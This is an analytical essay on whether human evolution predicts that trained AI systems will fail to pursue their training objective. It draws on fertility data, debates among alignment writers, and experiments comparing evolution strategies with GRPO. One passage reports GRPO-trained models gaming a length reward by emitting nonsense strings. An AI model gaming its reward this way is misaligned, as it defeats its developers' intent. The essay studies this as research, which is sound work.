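Another reply to Soares, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, stretches the definition of a maximiser to include any agent that makes its best attempt at a target. A mediocre maximiser might therefore rely on proxies or miss the best available option. Both a devoted parent of five and a rabbit could qualify. This definition drops the words "as such" and treats pursuit as a matter of performance. The author admitted to being left confused about what a maximiser is and has since marked the essay as deprecated.

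The evidence supports Soares on pursuit. With a few possible exceptions, people who know what inclusive genetic fitness is do not organise their lives around it.

### Births, contraception and population

Performance is harder to judge, though the statistics look bad at first. The United Nations (UN DESA, 2025) counts 871 million users of modern contraception in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. Over the same period, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 2.9 to 2.2. More than two thirds of people now live in countries where the average is below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality and no migration stays the same size in the long run. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine it is below 1.

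The world's replacement fertility rate is slightly higher than 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it at about 2.20. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conclude that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three other estimates of world fertility, which are slightly higher and range from 2.2 to 2.29.

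Forecasts differ more on when the population will peak. Aris reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's central projection puts it at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Recoveries from very low fertility have mostly not lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) follows 55 countries and territories where fertility had already dropped below 1.5 children per woman in 2006. Forty of them later recovered by at least 0.2 from their low point, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5.

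Low fertility is partly the result of people having fewer children than they want. In a survey of 14 countries for the UN's population fund, 39% of respondents gave lack of money as the main reason for this, according to Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025). But money can't be the whole explanation. Singapore is one of the richest countries in Asia and has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, yet Aris gives its fertility in 2025 as 0.87, a record low. In any case, someone whose overriding aim was to leave descendants would respond to high housing costs by accepting a more crowded home rather than having fewer children.

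These figures do not directly measure how far humans have drifted from fitness, because selection depends on how many offspring the carriers of one variant leave compared with the carriers of others. If every family halved in size, the population would shrink but no variant would gain or lose. Byrnes credits Sotala with a related point, that the average relative fitness of a species is fixed by definition and cannot fall. Judging how well people perform on relative fitness requires comparing what they do with what they could do. By that standard, a couple who could raise four children but use contraception to stop at one are performing badly, however many children their neighbours have. The number of contraceptive users is therefore better evidence than the birth rate, although some couples use contraception to space births, which can help the children they already have.

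### Cannell's case that humans are a success

Cannell uses an absolute measure, the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done very well, scoring more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. There were about 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024), so Cannell's figure implies a typical ape population of less than 820,000.

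Cannell compares evolution's record with the pessimists' fear that humans will optimise AI for human purposes and end up extinct, a score of zero. Evolution optimised brains for replication, and it too could have scored zero if intelligent species regularly became too clever to reproduce. The archaeological record might then contain the ruins of civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants. It contains none, and the one species that did develop advanced technology multiplied. Cannell accuses Soares of a "naive engineer fallacy", the mistake of criticising a detail of evolution's design (that people don't consciously optimise for fitness) when only the score matters.

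Cannell acknowledges one weakness in this evidence. We were bound to observe that our own species survived, because if the human line had died out on becoming intelligent, nobody would be here to discuss it. The absence of other ruined civilisations avoids this problem, but we would also find no ruins if no other species had come close to building a civilisation.

Commenters under Cannell's post object mainly to the measure. They argue that natural selection increases the relative frequency of genes, and that this can conflict with increasing their total number. One describes a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of it makes all members reproduce slightly less.

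Invented numbers can illustrate the conflict. Suppose that each organism inherits its type from a single parent, and that when none carries gene A, each leaves one surviving offspring on average. Carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but A also reduces everyone's offspring, by an amount that grows with its frequency and reaches 20% when every organism carries it. If 1% of organisms carry A at the start, more than 99% will carry it within a hundred generations, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by 10% each generation. By then the average organism leaves about 0.88 offspring (1.1 × 0.8), so selection has spread a gene that shrinks the population by about 12% per generation. A gene that helped everyone but left its carriers with slightly fewer offspring than non-carriers would disappear.

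Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger units. For example, genomes contain defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the organism's expense, and a gene that destroys its species eventually destroys itself. The commenters accept that such selection exists but consider it far weaker than selection among genes within a population. They also think Cannell chose the objective after seeing the result, and that any search would count as successful if its objective could be chosen this way.

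That last criticism is a good one, but part of Cannell's argument still holds. Humans are not close to extinction on any measure. Cannell has shown that humans perform well, but this is compatible with Soares's claim, which is about what humans pursue. Cannell comes close to saying so by calling the lack of conscious optimisation a detail.

The good performance may also be temporary. Cannell's forecast that humans will become the most successful species ever depends on current trends continuing, and the trend in births has since worsened. According to *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective*, the UN and US Census Bureau projections both lead to a population of zero if extended far enough. But the decline would be slow. The Census Bureau projects 10.9 billion people and 1.81 births per woman in 2100. If fertility stayed at that level and replacement was 2.1, each generation would be about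 14% smaller than the last, and the population would take about 64 generations, or nearly 2,000 years, to fall to 820,000, Cannell's figure for a typical ape.

Over such a long period, selection would probably intervene. One commenter argues that any heritable tendency to want many children should spread, because people who have many children leave more descendants. Another replies that culture changes much faster than gene frequencies, and that communities with high birth rates have so far been susceptible to the same outside influences as everyone else. Neither can settle the matter with present data, and how humans will perform on Cannell's own measure in the far future remains unknown.

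Other critics of the evolution argument say that a stronger drive to reproduce might have produced fewer people. Curiosity, friendship and ambition helped to build the industrial economy that feeds 8 billion people, and a species focused on having babies might never have built it. This is possible, but nobody can test it, whereas it is easy to observe that most people today have fewer children than they could support.

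Cannell's result is also hard to apply to AI because the success of a species is an aggregate over billions of individuals, many of whom have no children. That aggregate might be a reasonable guide to a future with many AI systems of similar power, each of which cares somewhat about human welfare. For a future with one dominant AI, the better comparison is a single person chosen at random, who might have no children.

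### Grace's wider objective

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) also argues that humans have done well, but by an even more generous standard. Grace writes that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas that people remember, tools that are easy to copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Grace thinks humanity has a fair chance of spreading to other stars and lasting a very long time, which very few things could do, and finds it striking that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago might lead there. Grace doesn't claim that people are trying as hard as possible to make humanity last, and thinks there is a large chance that they will ruin it.

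Several replies under Grace's post repeat the point that selection acts on relative frequency, so it can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction. Another reply argues that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so a species with almost any goals might be expected to attempt them. If humans colonise the galaxy, that will therefore be poor evidence that selection gave them the goal it was "aiming" at. The same reply adds that the result would be reassuring for AI only if developers wanted AI systems to do something already useful to those systems, but surviving and acquiring resources is close to the opposite of what developers are trying to achieve.

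A third reply questions whether there is a fact about what evolution selected for. Throughout the history of life, selection has rewarded only genes made of DNA. Suppose future people replace their DNA with some other molecule. They will have failed if we describe past selection as being for DNA, but succeeded if we describe it as being for heritable molecules of any kind. Both descriptions fit everything that has happened so far, and neither is the correct one. The same ambiguity arises when a developer asks what an AI's past rewards imply about a situation that never occurred in training.

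This ambiguity makes performance a poor property for a determination rule to predict unless someone specifies the measure in advance, because a writer can otherwise choose a measure that gives the answer they want. Humans do badly when judged against the number of children they could raise, very well on the number of human genes in existence, and perhaps extremely well on existence in general.

### Byrnes's surprise standard

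Byrnes proposes asking whether a designer would have been surprised, instead of asking what evolution wanted. The designer is Ev, a fictional demigod who creates humans 100,000 years ago and intends them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. Ev gives them a brain that learns during life and innate drives to guide the learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests groups of them in Africa at that time, adjusts the design until they do well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

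People still like sweet food and sex, as Sotala stresses, but some also care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Some take Ozempic because they dislike their evolved hunger, or hormonal contraception because they dislike how their reproductive systems evolved to work. The drive to explore evolved because it led people to get to know their surroundings, but it now keeps some of them indoors exploring the landscapes of video games.

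Ev would not be surprised that people lack an explicit desire for fitness, because she never gave them one and nobody in her tests knew what fitness was. She might be surprised by how much this omission mattered once people could remake their environment. Byrnes calls the question of whether she would be pleased "stupid", since she is fictional and one can attribute to her any of several aims that would have led her to make the same humans.

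The standard has advantages over arguments about the true objective of evolution. It doesn't depend on a choice between gene count and relative frequency, and it concerns something AI developers care about directly, whether they can foresee what their systems will do. It also explains why Cannell's and Grace's good news is less comforting than it sounds, since a developer who was astonished by an AI's behaviour would have been lucky if it turned out to score well on some reasonable reading of the objective.

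But how surprising the results are also depends on the designer. Byrnes considers the objection that Ev was rather dim and that many of these developments were predictable. A designer who gave humans a liking for sugar and knew they could invent things might have foreseen ice cream. Byrnes hopes that AI developers will do better but expects that some won't, and points out that an advanced AI could take a vast range of actions, including some that no human had thought of. Ev also went away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a considerable difference, if it is feasible.

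The surprise standard also gives inconsistent results across species. Byrnes imagines that Ev designed wasps and trees too and checked on each after 5,000 generations. Usually she found what she expected. When she didn't, the cause was mostly external, such as a colder climate or a new competitor. Humans surprised her far more because they changed their own circumstances. If this is right, surprise depends on the ability to keep producing new situations for oneself, rather than on selection for an outer objective, which wasps and trees share. An AI might or might not match humans in this ability, and the similarity between evolution and training is not evidence either way.

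### Predicting a mismatch without predicting goals

Many of those who use the evolution argument also hold that training leaves an AI's goals largely open. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky as writing that the choice of what to value has "unbounded degrees of freedom". Someone who believes this can consistently use the human case to predict that an AI won't pursue its training objective as such, but not to predict what it will pursue instead.

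Suppose a thousand different goals would all lead to top scores in training, one of them is the outer objective, and training is equally likely to produce any of them. With so many possible goals, a mismatch is likely (99.9%), but its content is unpredictable because each particular alternative has only a 0.1% chance. Learning which alternative evolution produced in humans does not raise that chance.

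The 99.9% also follows from the assumptions alone, so the human case adds nothing for someone who is sure of them. It is more useful to someone who doubts that the chances are equal and thinks a strong enough selection process might lead to pursuit of the outer objective despite the alternatives. For that person, the human outcome is some evidence against this idea, provided that humans and AI are alike in whatever determines what they pursue.

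The restriction on content also applies to optimists. Some of them hope that AI systems will acquire kindness and honesty under pressures like those that produced these traits in humans. Soares describes the hope as resting on two such pressures: an AI's limited mind would have to work through subgoals that might resemble ours, and other intelligent creatures would treat it better if they could understand and trust it. These optimists are predicting the content of an AI's goals from the content of human goals, and the cuckoo and the albatross show that a shared selection process doesn't justify such a prediction. They need a narrower determinant, such as repeated dealings with others who can detect cheating, and a reason to think that it fixes the outcome. Soares calls the hope wishful thinking that misunderstands where human kindness came from.

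Soares makes a stronger claim about performance, that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be very good. He reasons that the best options by two different standards tend to be far apart, so a small mismatch in training becomes a large one when a powerful AI optimises hard. Parents would still love children who had given up their genomes, and an AI might likewise keep pursuing something that had once accompanied human welfare. This argument does depend on what the goals are, because some standards diverge faster than others. Sucralose let people satisfy their liking for sugar without meeting their need for energy, but an AI that wanted people to be healthy and had been trained to make them live longer might satisfy both standards for a very long time.

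## The selection process as the determinant

If humans and trained AI systems share a feature that determines whether a system pursues its outer objective, the obvious candidate is the process that produced them. Some writers think natural selection and gradient descent are the same process under the right conditions. But that process is the determinant only if it also leads to the same outcome wherever it operates.

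### Sourbut's equivalence

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut proved that a simplified natural selection follows the gradient of fitness on average. The proof relies on six conditions:

1. Fitness is a fixed function of the genome, whatever the environment or other organisms do.
2. The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length, like the parameters of a network.
3. Mutations are symmetric, so every direction is equally likely.
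4. Mutations are extremely small.
5. The population is a single parent, which splits into an exact copy and a mutant. One of the two becomes the next parent.
6. Organisms don't exchange genes.

Selection in this model is partly random, but the mutant's chance of winning rises with its fitness advantage over the copy.

A genome with a single number, x, is enough to show why the average step follows the gradient. Suppose fitness rises by 2 for each unit of x, and a mutation either adds 0.1 to x or subtracts 0.1, with equal probability. The mutant is then fitter than the copy by 0.2 or less fit by 0.2. If its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its fitness advantage, the fitter mutant wins 55% of the time and the less fit one 45%. When the copy wins, nothing changes, so Sourbut counts a step only when a mutant wins. The average step is

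0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.01

If fitness rose twice as steeply, the chances would be about 60% and 40%, and the average step would be 0.02. If fitness didn't vary with x, the average step would be zero. For small mutations, the average step is proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 (except that selection increases fitness and training reduces loss). With many parameters, a mutation moves in a random direction. Only the part of the move along the slope affects the mutant's chances, so the sideways part cancels out on average.

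The result depends on the direction and size of mutations. If mutations that lower x were twice as common as those that raise it, the average step in the first example would be about −0.024, and x would fall even though fitness rises with x. Large mutations could jump across a valley of low fitness that gradient descent would never enter.

Sourbut says that none of the conditions fully holds in real natural selection, but he relaxes the last two. In a larger population, the proof still works if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises. It also works, in outline, when several mutations are spreading at once, if organisms mix their genes thoroughly and the mutations are too small to affect one another's chances.

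The first condition is harder to give up. The advantage of having sons depends on how many sons other parents have, so a trait that affects the sex ratio has no fixed fitness. Much of human social life is similar, since the value of being trusting or aggressive depends on how one's neighbours behave. Sourbut therefore compares real natural selection to gradient descent only over short periods. Over longer periods it is more like self-play, in which AI systems train by competing against versions of themselves and the standard for success keeps changing.

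### Noise, step size and splitting populations

One critic objects that "equivalent" should mean the same in every detail, and that Sourbut's model differs in several ways from stochastic gradient descent (the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random sample of the training data).

Unlike mutation, the noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples. If every example pushes two parameters in the same direction, each step moves them together, whichever examples are sampled, whereas symmetric mutations would often move them apart. Sourbut replies that adding a varying set of environments to the model would produce similar correlations, and that geneticists do find correlated traits in real organisms.

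Step size also differs. In the one-number example, no step can be longer than 0.1. With a slope of 40, the average step would be about 0.096, while a constant learning rate of 0.005 would give a step of 0.2. Sourbut considers this difference minor because engineers already use many variants of gradient descent that adjust the step size, and doubts that the choice of variant affects the conclusions people want to draw. The critic replies that engineers keep inventing variants because they behave differently, and that some find solutions with different characteristics.

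The last difference is that an evolving population can split into separate groups. The critic argues that a population spread over a landscape with billions of dimensions would probably do this, and would then resemble many separate training runs. Sourbut's model with several simultaneous mutations rules this out by assuming that everyone's genes eventually mix. Sourbut agrees that the formation of new species is a real difference between evolution and training, but thinks that leaving it out makes the model more relevant to machine learning.

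The critic's best argument is that Sourbut's result was almost guaranteed. If mutations are symmetric and tiny, only the slope of the fitness function distinguishes one direction from another in the model, so any average movement has to follow it. Nearly every optimiser that works from small local comparisons would give the same result. Sourbut has shown that natural selection and gradient descent belong to a large family of processes, but which motivations those processes produce remains an open question. Sourbut doesn't claim much more, and expects specific evidence about AI systems to displace analogies with natural selection quite easily.

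### Frank's force-metric-bias law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has a more general result that doesn't need Sourbut's restrictive conditions. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change produced by one round of learning or selection as

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ̄ is the average value of the parameters (in biology, the traits) and Δ means "change in".

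Suppose half the plants in a field are 1 metre tall and half are 3 metres tall, and the short ones leave 0.8 offspring for every 1.2 the tall ones leave. The force, f, is the slope of relative fitness against height, which is 0.2 per metre. The metric, M, is the variance of height, which is 1. Selection raises the average height by the product of the two, 0.2 metres. If all the plants were the same height, M would be zero and selection could not change the average, however great the advantage of being tall.

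The bias, b, covers changes that happen to the parameters directly. If poorer soil makes every plant 0.05 metres shorter than its parent, b is −0.05 and the average rises from 2 metres to 2.15. The noise, ξ, is chance variation that averages zero.

Gradient descent has the same four terms. f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and in the plain version M is the learning rate. Many versions add momentum, which belongs in b because it carries part of earlier steps into the next one. The random choice of training examples supplies ξ. Adam, a popular variant, also changes M by rescaling the step separately for each parameter.

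The law follows from the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

The first part is the covariance of relative fitness w with the trait, which measures how much the average changes because some types become more common. The second part is the average change within types, weighted by fitness. Frank rewrites the first part as a slope times a variance, which gives Mf, and the second part becomes b.

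This derivation requires almost no assumptions about the process, and Frank describes the law at this stage as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Natural selection and gradient descent match because the notation fits both. The notation would fit them equally well if one always produced systems that pursue their outer objective and the other never did.

The law does contain a determination rule. The values of Mf, b and ξ fix the next change in the average parameters, whatever else is true of the population. But this rule's resultant is a change in parameters, and its determinant is the values of those terms, which humans and AI systems don't share.

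Frank also distinguishes two kinds of learning within a larger selection process. In non-heritable learning, an individual improves its inherited parameters during its life but passes on only the original ones. In heritable learning, it passes on the improved parameters.

A model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan shows that learning can guide evolution even when offspring inherit none of what their parents learned. Each individual inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one string, out of about a million, has high fitness. Mutation and selection alone would almost never find it, because a string with 19 correct digits is no fitter than one with none. The model then lets each individual try random changes during its life. Individuals born close to the target are more likely to reach it and so leave more offspring, which means selection can then favor strings that are only partly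 correct.

According to Frank, selection builds a better learning process when learning is not heritable, and a better response to the particular challenge when it is. People inherit their parents' genes but not their acquired habits and tastes, whereas each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters the last step produced. Frank's equations cover both cases, so evolution and gradient descent can follow the same law and still differ in a way that could well affect motivations.

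### Gradient descent as cumulative selection

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) classes both natural selection and gradient descent as cumulative selection, without claiming that they are mathematically equivalent. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. The last condition prevents the system from losing its progress.

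Arthur illustrates the power of such a process with a combination lock that has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Opening it by guessing all the letters again every second would take about 10²⁵ years on average. Keeping each correct letter and spinning only the other wheels would take, on average, at most about 10 minutes. This is not natural selection in the usual sense, because there is no population and nothing reproduces.

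Arthur thinks a neural network in training fits the same description. Its features are its parameters, which vary because each step uses a random sample of the data. When the loss is high, the slope tends to be steep, so the parameters change quickly. Near an optimum they barely move. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last. Arthur considers the objection that the variation isn't really random, since the gradient steers it. Arthur's answer is that a breeder also steers variation, and that including such cases in the description does little harm.

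The category is broad. Arthur's other examples include a grove of genetically identical aspens, the sex ratio of a population and the reflectivity of a planet covered in daisies. None of these has motivations, so membership in the category can't by itself determine a system's goals. Arthur compares the category to a biological classification, in which calling something a plant explains less than calling it a fern, and says the neural network example is mainly meant to stimulate ideas.

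The account also gives the outer objective a somewhat secondary role, because cumulative selection favours persistence. A network can stay for a long time in a region where the slope is nearly flat but the loss is still high, so a state can persist even though the network performs the task poorly.

### Changing the process while keeping the task

Experiments can test whether the process matters by training the same model on the same task in two ways. The usual alternative to gradient descent in such experiments is a family of algorithms called evolution strategies. The algorithm makes a number of copies of a model, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and scores them all. It then moves the original model's parameters towards the noise that scored above average and away from the noise that scored below:

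θ → θ + α · (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the average, N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The method differs greatly from biological evolution because no copy has descendants of its own, but like natural selection it uses only the scores of whole variants.

An early dispute was about whether evolution strategies merely estimate the gradient by trial and error. The standard way to do that is the finite-difference method, which changes the parameters by a tiny amount and measures the effect on the score. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argued that evolution strategies instead improve the average score of the whole cloud of noisy copies. If one setting of the parameters scores 10 but nearly all its neighbours score 0,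 while another setting and its neighbours all score 8, a cloud centred on the second will have a much higher average score. In their experiments on a network of nearly 167,000 parameters, evolution strategies found solutions that held up better when the parameters were disturbed.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) responded with a proof that the difference between the two methods' estimates shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. But the proof assumes both methods use noise of the same size. The earlier result came from using wide noise instead of tiny changes, so both papers can be right.

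*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to train all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per step. The paper compared this method with PPO and GRPO, two forms of gradient-based reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model answer each question several times and then adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, PPO by 17.9 and GRPO by about 21.

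Their second experiment bears more directly on motivations. They rewarded a model of 7 billion parameters for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned a high reward. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards but never produced nonsense in the four runs they examined for each setting. A strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour stopped the nonsense under GRPO, but it also changes the outer objective. Without the penalty, the two methods produced different behaviour from the same reward.

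Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick such as printing nonsense usually works only for a narrow range of parameters, so a method that scores many copies of a model, each with slightly different parameters, is less likely to settle on it. They had no direct evidence for this explanation and studied the behaviour with a single model and task.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got less favourable results for evolution strategies. They trained two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. They also tested how well a model trained on Countdown retained its ability to choose sensible endings for short passages. Its accuracy stayed stable with GRPO, but with evolution strategies it fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after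 Countdown performance had levelled off.

Both teams trained the same two models on Countdown. After GRPO training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 14% for Qiu and colleagues and 56.4% for Abdi and colleagues. With evolution strategies, it scored 37.3% and 53.0%. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored about 14% and 37.6% with GRPO, and 16.8% and 15.2% with evolution strategies. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible reasons for the differing results. For each model, the gap between the two teams' GRPO scores is larger than the gap between the methods in either study, so knowing which method was used doesn't reliably predict even the score.

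Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, examined how the parameters themselves had changed. They trained a model of 4 billion parameters on four tasks, first separately and then one after another. On separate tasks the two methods reached similar accuracy:

| Task | Before training | Evolution strategies (300 steps) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
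| Mathematics | 61.8% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% |

In the sequence of tasks, evolution strategies moved the parameters about 100 times as far as GRPO, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. Most of this movement was a random walk. Noise accumulates along directions that don't affect the score, because nothing cancels it. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for the expected squared distance, α²Td/N, where T is the number of steps and d the number of parameters. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, the predicted distance is √7,500, or about 86.6. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3.

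Models partway between the two sets of parameters still performed well. But the two training methods had different side effects. After all four tasks, evolution strategies had lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge by 3.7 points, while GRPO had raised it by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies had raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while GRPO had lowered it by 1.3.

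These results count against the idea that processes with the same average direction must produce the same system. Noise accounts for nearly all the distance travelled in these experiments, so the critic's objection to Sourbut about noise is relevant here. However, the experiments are a limited test of motivations, because none of them measured what a model pursues for its own sake. All the models had also acquired most of their abilities and habits through ordinary training by gradient descent before the comparison began.

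### Selection theorems

One could also defend the selection process as a determinant by arguing that its details don't matter, because any sufficiently strong selection in a given kind of environment must favour systems of a certain form. In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to prove results of this kind. A selection theorem identifies something about the "type signature" of the agents that selection will favour. This is the form of an agent's goals and beliefs and how they fit together, such as whether its goals amount to a single numerical scale and what that scale ranks.

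The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, shows how selection could determine behaviour regardless of the mechanism behind it. Suppose many gamblers repeatedly make a bet that they have a 60% chance of winning, and each win earns them as much as they staked. Staking everything every time gives the highest expected wealth, but only about 0.6% of those who do so still have any money after ten bets. Over many bets, the gamblers who stake 20% of their wealth each time will almost certainly overtake those who stake any other fixed share. They behave as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, whether they inherited the habit, learned it by trial and error or copied it from a book.

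Coherence theorems are better known in AI safety. Roughly, they show that unless an agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical function, another strategy would leave it better off without giving anything up. This needs qualification when an agent's choices depend on its past. For example, a worker might have one of two jobs, one that pays more and one that leaves more free time, and refuse to swap whichever job they started with. No single ranking explains both refusals, but the worker never gives something up without getting something in return. According to *Selection Theorems*, the result for such agents is that their goals take the form of several scales, and they refuse any option that is worse on one scale without being better on another.

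The same post says that this argument and the coherence theorems show that some strategies are worse than others, but don't directly address selection. All else being equal, we would expect selection to remove the worse strategies. But real selection may not find the better strategy, or the brain or network needed to carry it out may require too many resources.

A proven selection theorem would be a stronger basis for prediction than any resemblance between equations, because we would know from it which environments produce which kind of agent. But if AI training met the theorem's conditions, the conclusion would follow without the human case, so the analogy would fail the non-redundancy test. The human case could still help check whether the theorem's assumptions are realistic.

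These theorems also concern the form of an agent's goals, not their content. A creature that maximises its inclusive genetic fitness can satisfy a coherence theorem, and so can one that maximises the number of paintings in the world. The gamblers who stake 20% need not care about the logarithm of their wealth. To support the evolution argument, a theorem would have to specify when selection produces a system that pursues the outer objective itself, and neither the coherence theorems nor the Kelly criterion does this.

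### Match and constancy

Humans and AI systems share the determinant if it is Frank's general equation or Arthur's category, but not if it is Sourbut's full set of conditions, which human evolution doesn't meet. A defender of the evolution argument can reasonably choose an abstract description, such as "a process whose average step follows the slope of a score", but then has to show that goals stay constant across the processes that fit it.

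A small extension of the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why constancy fails. Suppose a program has two parameters, a for its attraction to doors and b for its attraction to red things. Every door in training is red, so the reward depends only on a + b and is highest when that sum is 1. The slope is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts.

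| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Choice between a blue door and a red wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | Door |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | Red wall |

The process, the reward and the training mazes are the same in both rows, but the programs have different starting points, which are one kind of inductive bias. Both end with the highest possible reward, yet one mainly seeks doors, as the designers intended, and the other mainly seeks red things.

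Sourbut's version of natural selection would take the same path on average, but its random steps would continue after the sum reached 1. Selection would correct any step that changed the sum, but not one that raised a and lowered b equally. A lineage that began by seeking doors could therefore drift into seeking red things with no loss of fitness.

A strict rule based on the direction of change is therefore false, at least for systems as simple as this one. A statistical rule might still hold if nearly all starting points and random paths led to systems that don't pursue the outer objective. But evidence for that would have to come from the starting points and paths of real AI systems, because both rows of the table are equally compatible with the fact that both processes climb a slope.

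What a selection process produces also depends on its outer objective, the criterion by which candidates are scored. Dog breeders have used much the same process to produce dogs that guard sheep and dogs that herd them, by choosing different animals to breed from.

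## The outer objective as the determinant

Perhaps the outer objective determines what a system wants and the process matters little, since breeders who select for a different trait get a different dog. The simplest such rule is that any two systems shaped for the same objective want the same things. We can't use this rule to predict AI goals from human evolution, because evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness and nobody trains AI systems for that. Developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly.

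Yudkowsky's wording in "AGI Ruin" suggests a more promising determinant, the kind of objective. Inclusive genetic fitness and a training loss are both exact and fairly simple to state, and perhaps all such objectives lead to the same result. In an essay on genetic fitness, Sotala denies that the two are the same kind of objective. Even if they are, the rule holds only if systems with the same objective turn out alike, and breeders and AI researchers have produced evidence on whether they do.

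### Sotala on what evolution selected for

Sotala argues that the target of selection is the trait itself, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours it. For example, a breeder might want paler moths in a population of 100, where a single gene controls colour and 60% of its copies are the pale version. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two pale copies reproduce, along with 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the population's 120 pale copies pass on 5,400 copies and its 80 dark ones pass on 2,600. Fitness, counted as copies passed on per original copy, is 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark, and the pale share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

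These figures show how much the breeder favours paleness. It would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness and that this happened to help pale moths. Sotala thinks it would be just as odd to say this about selection by birds, since the equations are the same.

What natural selection favors also keeps changing. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until soot blackened the cities and dark moths became better hidden from birds. Pale moths returned once the air was cleaner. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, the toxin is a waste of energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless too and disappears, which leaves the population vulnerable to the next bacterium that makes both. By contrast, developers who train a network to classify pictures reward the same thing throughout. Sotala concludes that, if the analogy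 holds at all, AI systems should be more likely than humans to do what their training selected for.

The second half of the essay argues that humans haven't strayed far from what selection favoured in them. People have separate desires for sex, for children and for looking after children, and they weighed these against other desires according to circumstances long before modern contraception, as they still do. The Ache, who foraged in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and 54 of the 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have large ones. On this view, people who limit their families today are weighing their desires as their ancestors did, in conditions more like a forager's than a farmer's.

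One commenter accepts nearly all of these facts but thinks the breeder and the birds are different cases. Pale moths have more offspring because the breeder chooses their colour, whereas dark moths spread in a sooty city because they survive, without anyone choosing a colour. We can tell the cases apart by changing which colour helps moths survive. If the soot clears, natural selection stops favouring dark moths, but a breeder who likes pale moths will keep choosing them whatever the air is like. By this test, the outer objective of natural selection is fitness after all, and the traits are means to it.

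Another commenter notes that selection has always favoured the same conditional trait, a long coat in a cold climate and a short one otherwise. Fitness amounts to an enormous list of such conditionals. No animal carries the whole list, because brains use a lot of energy. A dragonfly with a brain large enough to understand fitness could not live as a dragonfly does.

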